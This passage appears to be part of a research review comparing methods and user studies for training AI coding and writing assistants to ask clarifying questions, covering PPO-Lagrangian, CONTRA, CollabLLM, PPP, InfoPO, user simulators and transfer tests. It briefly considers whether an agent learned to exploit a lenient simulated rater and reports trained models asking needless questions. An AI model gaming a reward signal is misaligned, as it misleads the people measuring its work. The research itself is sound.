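| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows questions | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| Ask-or-Assume, with a second agent that checks whether to ask | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
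| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

CONTRA found about twice as many missing details as the plain prompt, with slightly higher precision, but it still missed 62% of them. In a separate comparison with Qwen3.8-27B, it asked about 20.7% of the missing details, while Claude Code asked about 6.3%. Both asked something on only 5% of the intact problems (four out of 80). The PPO study has no equivalent figure.

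With GPT-5-mini, running the programs contributed less than two other steps of the method. Leaving it out lowered F1 from 35.4% to 32.6%. Leaving out the check for questions that the request already answers lowered F1 to 29.1%, and leaving out the step that picks questions one at a time lowered it to 26.7%.

Better questions also had only a small effect on the final programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 57.3% of problems with CONTRA and 56.1% with the plain prompt. GPT-5.5 solved 64.6% with CONTRA, 64.0% with ClarifyGPT and 62.5% with the plain prompt. The percentages fit a set of 328 problems, which would mean CONTRA beat the next-best method by four problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro and by two with GPT-5.5. The models may also have memorized some of these problems, as Fang and colleagues warn, and so have needed the answers to their questions less.

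These results make it less likely that better questions account for most of PPO-Lagrangian's gain. CONTRA substantially improved the choice of questions but gained one or two points in solved problems, while PPO-Lagrangian gained six to nine points in tests passed with budgets of 0.75 and 1.0. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different models, problems and scores.

### The cost of each approach

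One PPO-Lagrangian run took about 11 hours on two A100 graphics processors, or 22 processor-hours, and included 2,560 practice conversations. All ten runs together took about 220 processor-hours, plus the fees for GPT-4o-mini. Once trained, the model needs no extra computation to choose its questions. Changing the model or the question limit requires another run.

CONTRA works with commercial models that users cannot retrain, but it adds work to every task. Ten questions that reach the final check require 60 programs. A faster version checks each question only just before asking it, which reduced the number of candidate checks by 66% to 96%. F1 changed by at most 1.8 points for three of the four agents but fell from 50.5% to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

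CONTRA is also available as a plugin for Claude Code, which instead reviews the finished code and reports choices that the user may want to change. In one demonstration, the user asked for support for a compression format in a Python library. Writing the code cost $0.47, and the report and its tests added $0.23.

At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, one PPO-Lagrangian run would cost $44, as much as the plugin's extra work on about 190 such tasks. The comparison is biased in favor of training, because the plugin used a large commercial model on a real code repository, while the PPO run trained a 7-billion-parameter model to complete short exercises.

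## Whether training against simulated users helps real ones

CollabLLM, SWEET-RL, InfoPO, PPP and PPO-Lagrangian all trained assistants with language models playing the user. These simulated users write clear messages, rarely lose patience and can look up the answers. An assistant could do well with them and still annoy real users who are in a hurry or have never thought about what it asks, such as which duplicate record to keep.

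In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant with different user simulators, kept everything else the same, and had people compare the results. People liked the assistant trained with a CollabLLM-style simulator no better than the untrained one, but they did prefer the assistant whose simulator had been trained on real users' messages.

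### Role-players and a simulator trained on real users

The assistant was Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model. It held conversations of up to five exchanges with a simulated user, and two judge models then scored each conversation from 0 to 10 for helpfulness. GRPO used the average score as the reward. The judges received a short summary of what the user wanted, but the assistant did not. There were no hidden tests, so the reward depended entirely on the judges' scores.

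All the simulators came from the same model, Qwen2.5 14B. Three of them were role-players, meaning chat models with written instructions to behave like a user:

- The basic role-player follows CollabLLM's instructions for acting like a busy, vague user. It invents the whole conversation from the summary.
- The role-player with real openings starts with a message that a real person once sent to a chatbot, and invents the rest.
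- The role-player with personas also starts with a real message, and often gets a random personality. One is an impatient user who may answer a question with "just guess", and another makes a typing error in every fifth word.

Suh and colleagues fine-tuned the remaining simulator on the users' messages from about 269,000 English conversations in WildChat, a collection of people's chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The simulator learned to predict what a user would type next and when they would leave. Its conversations also start with a real message.

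To measure realism, Suh and colleagues replayed real conversations and had each simulator write the user's next message. The fine-tuned simulator came closer to the real messages in length, punctuation, typing errors and meaning. The largest difference was in ending the conversation, which the role-players almost never did when the real person had. If the simulated user never leaves, the assistant can ask extra clarifying questions without losing reward, unless the reward includes a penalty for them.

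The fine-tuned simulator sometimes repeated its previous message, so the researchers had to detect these repeats and generate a new message.

### What 283 people preferred

The 283 participants each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with the help of two anonymous assistants. Both assistants' replies to every message appeared side by side. The participant chose the better reply, and the conversation continued from it for at least five turns.

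| Comparison | Share won by the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the basic role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with the basic role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more personal and attentive to context, though some found its responses too long. They praised the assistant trained with the basic role-player for being thorough, but often said it was stiff and used too many bullet points.

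The basic role-player also invents the user's first message, so it differs from the fine-tuned simulator in two ways. People did not try the assistants trained with the other two role-players, but Suh and colleagues compared all four assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult WildChat conversations that they had kept out of training. Each assistant writes one reply to a fixed conversation, and three judge models check it against a list of requirements.

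The assistant trained with the basic role-player won 55.4% of these comparisons against the untrained assistant. The figure rose to 59.9% with real openings, 61.3% with personas and 68.4% with the fine-tuned simulator. Real openings therefore account for about a third of the 13-point difference between the basic role-player and the fine-tuned simulator. The 50.6% in the human study is for an assistant trained with the weakest role-player, and a better role-player might have produced an assistant that people preferred.

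The advantage of the fine-tuned simulator also varied with the type of task. Compared with training against the basic role-player, training against it raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing. The difference was not statistically significant in coding and debugging. Neither kind of training significantly changed how often the assistant met requirements for correct code. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on tasks with a correct answer depends more on problem-solving ability than on how the assistant deals with the user.

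WildBench ends after a single reply, so a clarifying question cannot lead to a better program. Its results therefore don't show that the simulator is unimportant for learning to clarify programming requests.

The human study also put clarifying questions at a disadvantage. When participants compared a question with a finished draft, they had not yet seen what the question would achieve. If they chose the question, both assistants saw the answer on the next turn, so the one that asked gained no advantage from it. The study shows that the choice of simulator can matter to people, but it provides little evidence about whether they benefit from clarifying questions.

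### Practising with one simulator and meeting another

Suh and colleagues also tested every assistant with every simulator, including a second fine-tuned one that no assistant had trained with. It was fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations, most of them with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini. The table gives the judges' scores, converted to a 0–100 scale. Each row is a simulator, and each column is an assistant, named after the simulator it trained with.

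| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Basic role-player | Real openings | Personas | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-player with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

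The assistant trained with the basic role-player scored 20 points higher than the untrained one when tested with the same role-player, but only 12 points higher with either fine-tuned simulator. The assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator gained 20 to 24 points in every test. Assistants trained with role-players still beat the untrained assistant in every test, although a large part of their improvement depended on the simulator. The claim in the paper's summary that they fail to generalise is therefore too strong.

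A test with the training simulator would not have shown this, because all four trained assistants score within about a point of one another in the first row. Researchers who train and test with the same simulator, or with two similar ones, can easily overestimate what their assistant has learned.

The table also raises doubts about the judges, which had supplied the training rewards. Even in conversations with a realistic simulator, they scored the assistant trained with the basic role-player 12 points above the untrained one, but people in the writing study saw no difference between the two.

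### Larger simulators, and training without one

A more capable model does not necessarily make a better role-player. When Suh and colleagues used Qwen2.5 14B for the role-player with personas, the trained assistant won 61.3% of WildBench comparisons with the untrained assistant. When they used the newer Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 32B instead, the resulting assistants won 60.0% and 63.3%. None of these differences is significant.

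Size did help the fine-tuned simulator. Assistants trained with its 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions won 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of comparisons, so only the increase from 14 to 32 billion made a clear difference. Suh and colleagues argue that a stronger chat model writes more fluently but not more like a person, while a larger fine-tuned model predicts people's messages more accurately.

The researchers trained only one assistant for each simulator and starting model, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance in training. But when they repeated the experiment with an assistant half the size, the four main simulators ranked in the same order.

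Another assistant was trained without a simulator, by writing single replies to real WildChat conversations, which the same judges scored. On WildBench it did about as well as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, winning 49.3% of their comparisons, and it beat all three assistants trained with role-players. So for ordinary replies, training with a role-player was worse than training without a simulator. But WildBench favours this kind of training, because it also tests single replies to real conversations.

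### Writers who liked CollabLLM

Other studies found that people did benefit from assistants trained with simulated users. In the *CollabLLM* study, 201 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the same three types of document as Suh and colleagues' participants. Each worked for at least eight turns with one anonymous assistant, which was either the original Llama 3.1 8B, the same model with a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions, or the CollabLLM version.

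CollabLLM raised user satisfaction by 17.6% compared with the original Llama. Its users spent 10.4% less time than users of the original model and 15.6% less than users of the prompted version. On a scale from 1 to 10, 56.9% of CollabLLM's users gave their document at least a 9, compared with 39.3% of the original model's users. Ratings of the original model fell in later turns of the conversation, while CollabLLM's rose.

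The comments suggest that questions contributed to this. One participant praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of". A simulated user with a finished goal document can't benefit in this way. A user of the prompted model complained that it kept asking the same questions, and one CollabLLM user also had to repeat information.

### Fewer answers, better images

The image-generation study by Pranav M R and colleagues tested clarifying questions more directly. Their assistant, Qwen3 8B, had learned to recover hidden details of an image by questioning a role-player. In the human study, 76 people completed 456 rounds, half with the trained assistant and half with the untrained one. In each round, the participant saw a target image, described it and answered up to 15 questions, one at a time. They could stop at any time, and the assistant then wrote the final description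 for an image generator.

With the trained assistant, the final images came closer to the targets, even though people answered an average of 2.81 questions per round instead of 4.90. Rounds were also shorter, at 440 seconds instead of 534. But the questions were about 21 words longer and the answers about 17 words longer, so people read and wrote more text in total.

Both assistants asked a question at every turn, whether or not they needed one. The study therefore shows that training improved the questions, but not that the assistant learned when to ask. The improvement didn't appear when people answered fewer than two questions, which suggests it came from the conversation rather than from better guesses.

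The trained assistant's advantage was much smaller with real people than with simulated users. Pranav M R and colleagues used an embedding model, which represents texts and images as lists of numbers, to measure how much closer the result came to the target during the conversation. With simulated users, the advantage ranged from 0.040 to 0.195, depending on the conditions and whether they compared texts or images. With people, it ranged from 0.014 to 0.034, probably in part because they left less to ask about. Their first descriptions had a median length of 74 words, whereas the simulated requests had up to 15 details deliberately removed.

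People also stopped answering for different reasons than the simulated users did. Pranav M R and colleagues trained a second version with impatient simulated users, who each left after a random number of questions, regardless of their quality. This version recovered no more details from impatient users than the one trained with patient users (65.9% against 69.1% when both asked a fixed number of questions). Real people stopped sooner with the better assistant, perhaps because they felt they had said enough. The longer questions may also have tired them, though the better images make this less likely.

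### Programmers and PPP

Of these human studies, only the one by Sun and colleagues involved programmers working with a coding agent. The students who rated *Curiosity by Design* only compared questions and finished conversations. Kong and colleagues tested InfoPO only with simulated users.

Sun and colleagues recruited 33 people with programming experience. Most had more than three years of experience and had already used agents such as Claude Code or Cursor. They worked on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified with three anonymous agents: Seed OSS 36B before and after PPP training, and GPT-5. Each session began with a short message about the problem. The participant could then answer the agent's questions or make further requests.

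| | Seed OSS before training | PPP version | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score from participants | 3.45 | 3.75 | 3.79 |
| Issues resolved | 70% | 71% | 85% |

The PPP agent asked a question in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the other two agents. Participants thought it asked about the right number of questions in 79% of its sessions, and often said the other two asked too few. They also rated the PPP agent's questions more helpful.

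People were more satisfied with the trained agent even though it resolved only one more of the 100 issues than the untrained agent. With simulated users and vague requests, training raised the agent's success on the same issues from 29% to about 36%. The human participants could see the complete issue and the correct fix, and could keep correcting the agent until it resolved the issue. That may explain why even the untrained agent succeeded so often and why better questions made little difference to the success rate.

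The 300 sessions came from 33 people, about nine each, so the scores are not independent. A few participants with strong preferences could account for part of the 0.30-point gain.

Participants also complained that the PPP agent's questions could be too general, too numerous or repetitive. When they couldn't provide a detail, it sometimes repeated itself without making progress. By their ratings, it asked more low-effort questions than the untrained agent but also more high-effort ones, which had been very rare in training. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the difference between real effort and the simulator's estimates of it.

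### Other simulated users and other preferences

Sun and colleagues also tested the PPP agent with different models playing the user. The table covers the task of finding the functions to change.

| Simulated user | Low-effort sessions | Task score (F1) | Preference followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.45% | 58.06 | 83.25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.90% | 56.65 | 95.88% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 85.55% | 56.66 | 83.73% |
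| GPT-5 Nano (used in training) | 75.55% | 56.26 | 89.26% |
| GPT-4o | 74.85% | 54.66 | 92.12% |

They conclude that performance varies only slightly. This is true of the task score, but the share of low-effort sessions varies by almost 15 percentage points across models. The simulated user both answers the questions and rates the effort, so the agent can appear to require little effort with one model and a fair amount with another. GPT-5 Nano's figure is near the bottom of the range, which is reassuring because it means the agent had not simply learned to exploit a lenient rater.

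Kong and colleagues similarly tested the Qwen2.5 version of InfoPO with different simulated users. On ColBench, the average of the share of tests passed and the share of tasks solved was 48.0% with GPT-4o-mini, the simulated user from training, 48.3% with GPT-4o-mini under stricter instructions, and 50.2% with GPT-4.1. The difference was larger on the customer-service tasks of τ²-Bench, where the average rose from 17.3% to 21.5% with GPT-4.1. The simulated user there must also operate tools, and its mistakes can make the agent fail.

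Neither the PPP test nor the InfoPO test included the untrained model or a competing method, so the results don't show how much of the benefit of training remained when the simulated user changed. The new users were also role-players with the same access to the answers. In Suh and colleagues' table, the assistant trained with the basic role-player kept most of its gain with other role-players but lost more of it with a simulator modelled on people. These tests would probably have missed this larger loss.

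PPP also got better at following the eight preferences not used in training as training went on, whereas a version without the preference reward improved at first and then got worse. For a user who wanted questions in JSON, that version's compliance fell from nearly 100% to about 30%.

However, these preferences mostly concern the form of a question. The simulated user still knows the full issue and answers in the same way. The results show that PPP preserved the agent's ability to follow instructions about its questions, but a user who is confused or changes their mind would be a harder test.

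### Why the findings disagree

The sharpest disagreement is between *CollabLLM* and Suh and colleagues. Both studies tested writing, and Suh and colleagues copied CollabLLM's instructions for the simulated user and followed its study protocol. So the kind of task can't explain why CollabLLM's users were more satisfied while the assistant Suh and colleagues trained with the basic role-player made no difference.

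One possible explanation is that CollabLLM was first trained on GPT-4o's replies, whereas Suh and colleagues trained their assistants only on the assistants' own replies. Their experiment therefore better isolates the simulator's effect.

The studies also had people judge the assistants differently. CollabLLM's participants worked with one assistant and rated the whole experience, so they had time to see whether its questions were useful. Suh and colleagues' participants chose between individual replies. A model that asks good questions could do well in the first format but be chosen only about half the time in the second.

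The reward may matter more for programming. Suh and colleagues rewarded whatever two judges considered helpful. CollabLLM combined a judge's score with a comparison to a reference document. Pranav M R and colleagues rewarded the recovery of specific hidden details, and PPP's task score depended on naming the right functions. An assistant that has to recover a hidden specification can't earn the task reward merely by pleasing the simulated user, so an unrealistic simulator could do less harm, as long as it answers questions correctly.

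The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, since the studies differed in many other ways. The judges can't be the whole problem, because training with the same judges and a more realistic simulator produced an assistant that people preferred. A direct test would repeat Suh and colleagues' experiment on programming tasks, rewarding the assistant when its code passes hidden tests.

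The human studies with hidden specifications also gave participants an advantage that ordinary users lack. Participants in the image study could look at the target throughout, and PPP's programmers had the full issue and the correct fix. They were almost as well informed as the simulated users, whereas someone with a half-formed idea can't look up the answers. The PPP agent tended to repeat itself without making progress when a detail was missing, which suggests that such users would have a worse experience than the participants did.

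The conclusion also depends on which models are compared. PPP's gain over untrained Seed OSS shows that people appreciated an agent that asked more. But people were just as satisfied with GPT-5, a stronger model from 2025, which asked far fewer questions and resolved more issues.

A simulator fine-tuned on real programmers would be a natural next step, but it is harder to build than one for general conversation. Suh and colleagues' simulator is given only a short summary of what the user wants. For a programming task, it would have to make up answers to detailed questions, and those answers could contradict the hidden tests. They also report that it has trouble following long instructions, so giving it a full specification may not work. The simulator can also learn how people respond to clarifying questions only from conversations that contain such questions. These conversations are scarce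 even in records of real developers such as SWE-chat, where Claude Code seldom asked for clarification.

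## How well learned clarification carries over to new kinds of programming task

An assistant trained on short Python exercises may later have to fix a bug in a large project, or handle a request that is unclear in a way its training did not cover. Researchers call the part of a trained behaviour that persists through such changes "transfer".

The word covers at least four different changes. Suppose an assistant trained on exercises from which a researcher had deleted a rule, such as which customer records count as duplicates. It could then face:

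- a new problem of the same kind, such as merging two price lists without a rule for conflicting prices
- a new repository, where similar details are missing but the surrounding code is unfamiliar
- a new task format, such as a bug that affects several files instead of an exercise with one function
- a new kind of ambiguity, such as an example that contradicts the description

Good results on new problems are weak evidence that an assistant can handle new kinds of ambiguity. It could learn to spot descriptions that break off too early and ask about them in every new exercise, but still overlook a contradiction. The table shows what differed between training and test in six experiments.

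| Method | Training | Test | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Damaged HumanEval exercises | Other exercises with the same kinds of damage | Problems |
| ClarifyCoder | Damaged competition problems | Damaged HumanEval exercises | Problems and their style, plus some combinations of damage |
| CLARITI | GitHub issues | Issues from other repositories | Repositories |
| PPP | Finding the functions to change | Repairing the whole bug | Task format |
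| InfoPO | Five kinds of simulated conversation | Three other kinds | Task format, mostly outside programming |
| CollabLLM | Python programming | Questions about a text | Task format and kind of ambiguity, outside programming |

SWEET-RL trained and tested on tasks from the same benchmark. None of these seven methods held out one kind of ambiguity from its programming data for testing. Some other studies from 2026 changed the dataset or subject area between training and test, but they did not involve code.

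### New exercises with familiar faults

The PPO-Lagrangian test used new exercises damaged in the same ways as the training exercises, and Rajput and Vogelstein list other task types and natural ambiguity as untested. *ClarifyCoder* made a larger change between training and testing. It trained on 29,896 damaged problems from APPS, a collection of competition and practice problems whose descriptions average 293 words, and tested on short HumanEval functions. Each training problem had one kind of damage, so test exercises with two kinds were new to the model.

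The table compares the original DeepSeek Coder with the fine-tuned version that asked the most questions.

| Damage | Asks: original | Asks: fine-tuned | Correct programs: original | Correct programs: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 15% | 63% | 48% | 24% |
| Contradictory | 2% | 49% | 67% | 36% |
| Incomplete | 51% | 76% | 32% | 32% |
| Ambiguous and contradictory | 17% | 63% | 39% | 21% |
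| Ambiguous and incomplete | 57% | 80% | 37% | 35% |
| Contradictory and incomplete | 6% | 56% | 23% | 31% |

The habit of asking carried over to all three combinations of faults. This is modest transfer, since the model had practised on each fault separately. The researchers had also reworded some test exercises whose faults were too slight to prompt a question, which makes the faults easier to notice than in the original benchmark.

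The two models' shares of correct programs are only roughly comparable, because many don't correspond to a whole number of exercises out of the full set and so probably cover different subsets. The contrast between rows is still informative. The original model solved 67% of the contradictory exercises while asking hardly any questions, close to its 74% on undamaged ones, so asking more could have helped it only a little. The fine-tuned model asked questions about half of them and solved far fewer. It had learned to recognise contradictions in a new style of exercise, but hadn't learned that it could often ignore them.

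### From programming to reading comprehension

*CollabLLM* used online DPO to train a model on programming, then tested it, without further training, on Abg-CoQA, a dataset of questions about texts, each labeled ambiguous or clear. The model should ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous and answer directly when it is clear.

| Model | Asks when ambiguous | Answers directly when clear | Average of the two |
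|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 15.44% | 95.60% | 55.52% |
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 16.26% | 90.40% | 53.33% |
| CollabLLM | 52.84% | 72.32% | 62.58% |

The trained model asked for clarification on ambiguous questions more than three times as often as the original Llama. It also did so on 28% of the clear questions, up from 10%.

Some ability to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones transferred from programming to reading. If Llama had replaced a random 44% of its direct answers with clarifying questions, it would have sought clarification on about 53% of the ambiguous questions, as CollabLLM did, but also on about 49% of the clear ones. CollabLLM sought clarification on fewer of the clear ones.

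The value of the trade depends on how many questions are ambiguous. The average in the last column weights the two groups equally. If both mistakes are equally bad, the trained model makes the right choice more often than the original only when at least a third of the questions are ambiguous.

Abg-CoQA probably contains far fewer ambiguous questions. The paper's F1 scores, which depend on the mix of questions, are consistent with a share of about 11%. With that mix, CollabLLM chose correctly between asking and answering about 70% of the time, compared with 82% for the original Llama and 87% for GPT-4o. About four out of five of its clarifying questions were about something already clear. Its behaviour would be better than the original Llama's only if missing an ambiguity were about four times as bad as asking an unnecessary question.

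*CollabLLM* concludes that its collaborative strategies generalise effectively. The model's willingness to ask questions did clearly generalise, but its tendency to avoid unnecessary ones generalised less well. The interactivity score in the training reward may have contributed to this gap. The test recorded only whether the model asked or answered, not whether its questions were useful.

### From finding functions to repairing them

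The most direct evidence from programming comes from PPP. Sun and colleagues trained their agent to find the functions that need changing, then had it edit the code and run tests for the first 100 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Vague issues solved | 29% | about 36% |
| Precise issues solved | 55.8% | about 53% |
| Questions per vague issue | 0.10 | 1.8 |

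The agent's habit of asking questions carried over strongly to full repair. The agent asked more questions than on the localisation task, where it averaged 1.2, and a larger share of them required little effort from the simulated user. It may have asked more because a full repair gives it more to ask about.

The effect on repairs is less certain. The gain of 7 percentage points on vague issues closes about a quarter of the gap between vague and precise issues. With 100 issues, the standard error of this gain would be 6.6 points if the two sets of results were independent, so chance could produce a gain of this size. Chance could also easily produce the loss of almost 3 points on precise issues.

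If the gain on vague issues is real, it probably comes from the answers the agent got to its questions, because better skill at finding or repairing faults should also have raised success on precise issues, and it did not rise there. Sun and colleagues instead present the result as evidence that localisation skills transfer to the full task. They did not report how the agent trained on the task score alone performed on full repair, so it is unclear whether the rewards for considerate questions mattered.

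### Transferring a method or a habit

A training method can work on many tasks even if the models it produces don't transfer what they learn from one task to another. Kong and colleagues tried InfoPO on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Neither has a user to question, so the turn reward measured how much the environment's response to one action changed the model's next action. InfoPO's success rate kept rising, while the competing methods began repeating the same few patterns.

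These appear to be new training runs, with a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They are evidence that the algorithm is useful beyond conversations with users, but they don't test whether a model that has learned to question users about code keeps doing so in other settings.

The same distinction applies to CIGAsk, a method from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) that also rewards information gain. Its tests include Abg-CoQA, but the model was first trained again on that dataset. The paper states that this is not a zero-shot test, which would involve no training on the new task.

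InfoPO's results on UserGym are closer to showing that a habit of clarifying carries over. Three of UserGym's eight kinds of conversation were absent from training, and all three require the agent to work out an unclear goal. The table gives the scores for Qwen2.5 7B. Each row uses a different scale, so scores can only be compared within a row.

| Held-out conversation | Untrained | UserRL | InfoPO |
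|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.376 | 0.429 | 0.480 |
| Intention | 1.254 | 1.826 | 1.892 |
| Telepathy | 0.292 | 0.424 | 0.488 |

UserRL, which trains without InfoPO's turn reward, achieved between half and nine-tenths of InfoPO's improvement, so most of the transfer seems to come from practising with simulated users in general. All eight environments share the same interface, which lets the agent act, search or answer, so moving between them is a smaller change than moving from a Python exercise to a software project.

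Variety in the training data may also help. *CLAIM* (2026) compared fine-tuning on IN3, a single clarification dataset, with fine-tuning on a broader synthetic collection. The model trained on the broader collection remained competitive across three benchmarks of general requests. On one of them, CLAMBER, its accuracy was 62.0%, compared with 59.6% for a version of CLAIM that carried out the same clarification steps through prompts alone, so training helped only slightly there.

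### Which missing details models notice

Results on ClarifyCodeBench, the benchmark that the CONTRA experiments used, suggest that different kinds of ambiguity don't look alike to a model, so practice on one kind may not help with the rest. Fang and colleagues sorted the benchmark's deleted details into ten types and tested general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025, which could ask one question at a time for up to six rounds. A "hit" means that the model asked about the deleted detail.

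The table shows the easiest and hardest types for the five models tested without extended reasoning.

| Type of missing detail | Example of a question | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | How many decimal places should the program print? | 100% for three models |
| Units | Should the result be in seconds or minutes? | 66.7% for three models |
| Collection semantics | What makes an element active? | At most 16.7% |
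| Comparison rules | How should the program break ties? | At most 12.5% |
| Ordering and atomicity | Do the updates happen one by one or all at once? | 0% for three models |

Fang and colleagues conclude that models notice gaps in explicit, local constraints more easily than gaps in the hidden logic of a task. For example, an instruction about output is obviously incomplete if it omits the number of decimal places, but a missing tie-breaking rule may be hard to notice because "sort the players by score" is a complete sentence.

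The exact percentages are uncertain because some categories may be very small. Figures such as 66.7%, 16.7% and 12.5% would fit categories with perhaps three, six and eight cases, while undefined terms and output formats are much more common in the benchmark. The contrast between types is plausible, but a few more examples could change their order considerably.

The benchmark also measures difficulty by the number of missing details. The best hit rate was 30% on problems missing one detail, but the best rate for finding both details in problems missing two was only 8%. When three were missing, models almost never found them all. Fang and colleagues describe this as a sharp decline in clarification ability, but it mostly reflects the stricter requirement to find every detail, and isn't evidence that each detail is harder to find when several are missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the missing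 detail in 27% of problems with only one. At that rate, it should find two independent details about 7% of the time, and it actually found both 8% of the time.

The task descriptions were missing an average of 1.65 details. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, asked 0.29 questions per task, far too few to find them. Gemini asked 2.22 questions per task but still missed most of the deleted details, so asking more questions was not enough. Both models produced a share of correct programs more than 10 percentage points lower than with the complete descriptions. The newer models in the CONTRA study also missed most of the details when they were only given a prompt that allowed questions.

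Some of the benchmark's misses may be reasonable decisions not to ask. In one example, a program starts with a stack of 100 cards and processes at most 100 instructions, each of which adds or removes one card. The annotators deleted a sentence saying that the stack is never empty when a card has to be removed, but a programmer can work that out from the numbers. The model failed because its program started with an empty stack, which contradicts the description it was given. In another example, the annotators deleted a sample answer but left the instruction to find the shortest palindrome, and the model produced a longer one. Both failures look more like careless reading than a need for clarification.

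### One reading and no sign of doubt

A model might handle an unfamiliar kind of ambiguity if it could detect its own uncertainty. Methods such as ClarifyGPT rely on detecting uncertainty and generate a question only when several programs for the same request behave differently.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested whether unclear requests lead a model to write programs that behave differently from one another. They gave three 2025 models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 32B) original and deliberately unclear versions of short exercises and competition problems. For each task, they sampled up to ten programs and ran them on the same inputs. If all the programs behaved identically, they called this semantic collapse, and they called the collapse "detrimental" if the shared behaviour was wrong.

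One exercise from MBPP, a collection of beginner-level Python problems, was ambiguous without being deliberately altered. It asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. The tests expected the largest integer, but Claude consistently returned the largest number of any type, so ten samples did not reveal the other reading.

The models settled on a single wrong behaviour in 10% to 16% of the original MBPP exercises, and in 23% to 55% of versions that were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. These changes increased disagreement on average, but the models showed no disagreement in a large share of tasks.

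There was no such increase on LiveCodeBench, the source of ClarifyCodeBench's problems. The models collapsed on a wrong answer in 18% to 32% of the original tasks, and the rate was nearly the same on the damaged versions. The problems' example inputs and outputs may have made up for the missing text. Much of the collapse probably came from difficult problems that the models consistently got wrong, so identical wrong programs are not always a sign of ambiguity.

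Ten samples can also miss another reading of the request. In the duplicates example, suppose a model reads the request as referring to identical rows 80% of the time and to shared e-mail addresses 20% of the time. The chance that all ten programs use the first reading is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. More generally, ten identical results rule out, with 95% confidence, only alternatives that the model would produce more than 26% of the time. Lowering that threshold to 1% takes about 300 samples per task, which Richter and Papadakis estimate would cost over $391 for the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude, compared with $13 for ten samples each.

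A further experiment simulated a complete clarification process with GPT-4.1 mini. The model asked a question whenever the programs it generated behaved differently, and a second model answered using the intended solution. This raised the share of correct programs on ambiguous MBPP tasks from 36.4% to 51.3%, still well below the 75.8% on the original descriptions. The process returned a wrong program without asking anything on 23.0% of ambiguous tasks, 32.3% of tasks with incomplete descriptions and 49.7% of tasks with contradictory ones.

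Disagreement between programs can also lead the model to ask the wrong question. If two wrong programs differ only in how they handle an empty list, the model will ask about empty lists and leave the main misunderstanding in place. Richter and Papadakis found that programs agreed on a wrong solution more often after the first question than before it. Correct programs also became more common, and a user's answers naturally make programs agree more often, so this result does not mean the questions did harm.

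Models trained to ask clarifying questions can learn to do so even when their own samples agree. For example, they can learn that an unfinished sentence in a request calls for a question. With an outcome reward, they can also learn from confident mistakes, because a wrong program still fails the hidden tests. But both kinds of learning depend on the training tasks. If a kind of ambiguity was absent from training, the model may not recognise the wording as ambiguous and its samples may all agree, so nothing would prompt it to ask. This is an inference from the behaviour of general-purpose models, since Richter and Papadakis did not test any of the models trained by reinforcement learning to ask about code.

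They describe ClarifyCoder's training examples as a product of ClarifyGPT's clustering strategy, but *ClarifyCoder* itself describes a different procedure, in which Google's Gemini was given both the original and the damaged description and wrote the question from the difference. Its training questions could therefore cover gaps that sampling from a model would never reveal. CONTRA avoids part of this problem by starting from proposed questions, which lets it compare interpretations that ordinary sampling would miss, provided the model proposes the relevant question.

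### A test with one kind of ambiguity left out

A direct test of transfer would be to train an assistant on all kinds of ambiguity except one and then test it on the one left out. ClarEval is suitable for this because Li and colleagues separately introduced three kinds of ambiguity (missing goals, missing constraints and vague terms) into each of the same 750 programming problems, producing 2,250 tasks.

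A researcher could sort unclear requests into those with missing goals, missing constraints and vague terms, then train three policies that each leave out a different kind. A fourth policy would train on all three kinds, with the same total number of conversations. The test problems would have to be new to every policy, because a policy that had seen a problem with a vague term in training might remember the goal that the test version leaves out.

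The fourth policy shows how much direct practice on the withheld kind helps. Suppose the programs are correct on 40% of tasks with vague terms before training, 50% after training on all three kinds, and 47% after training without vague terms. Training without vague terms would then give 7 of the 10 percentage points gained by training on all three kinds, a transfer of 70%.

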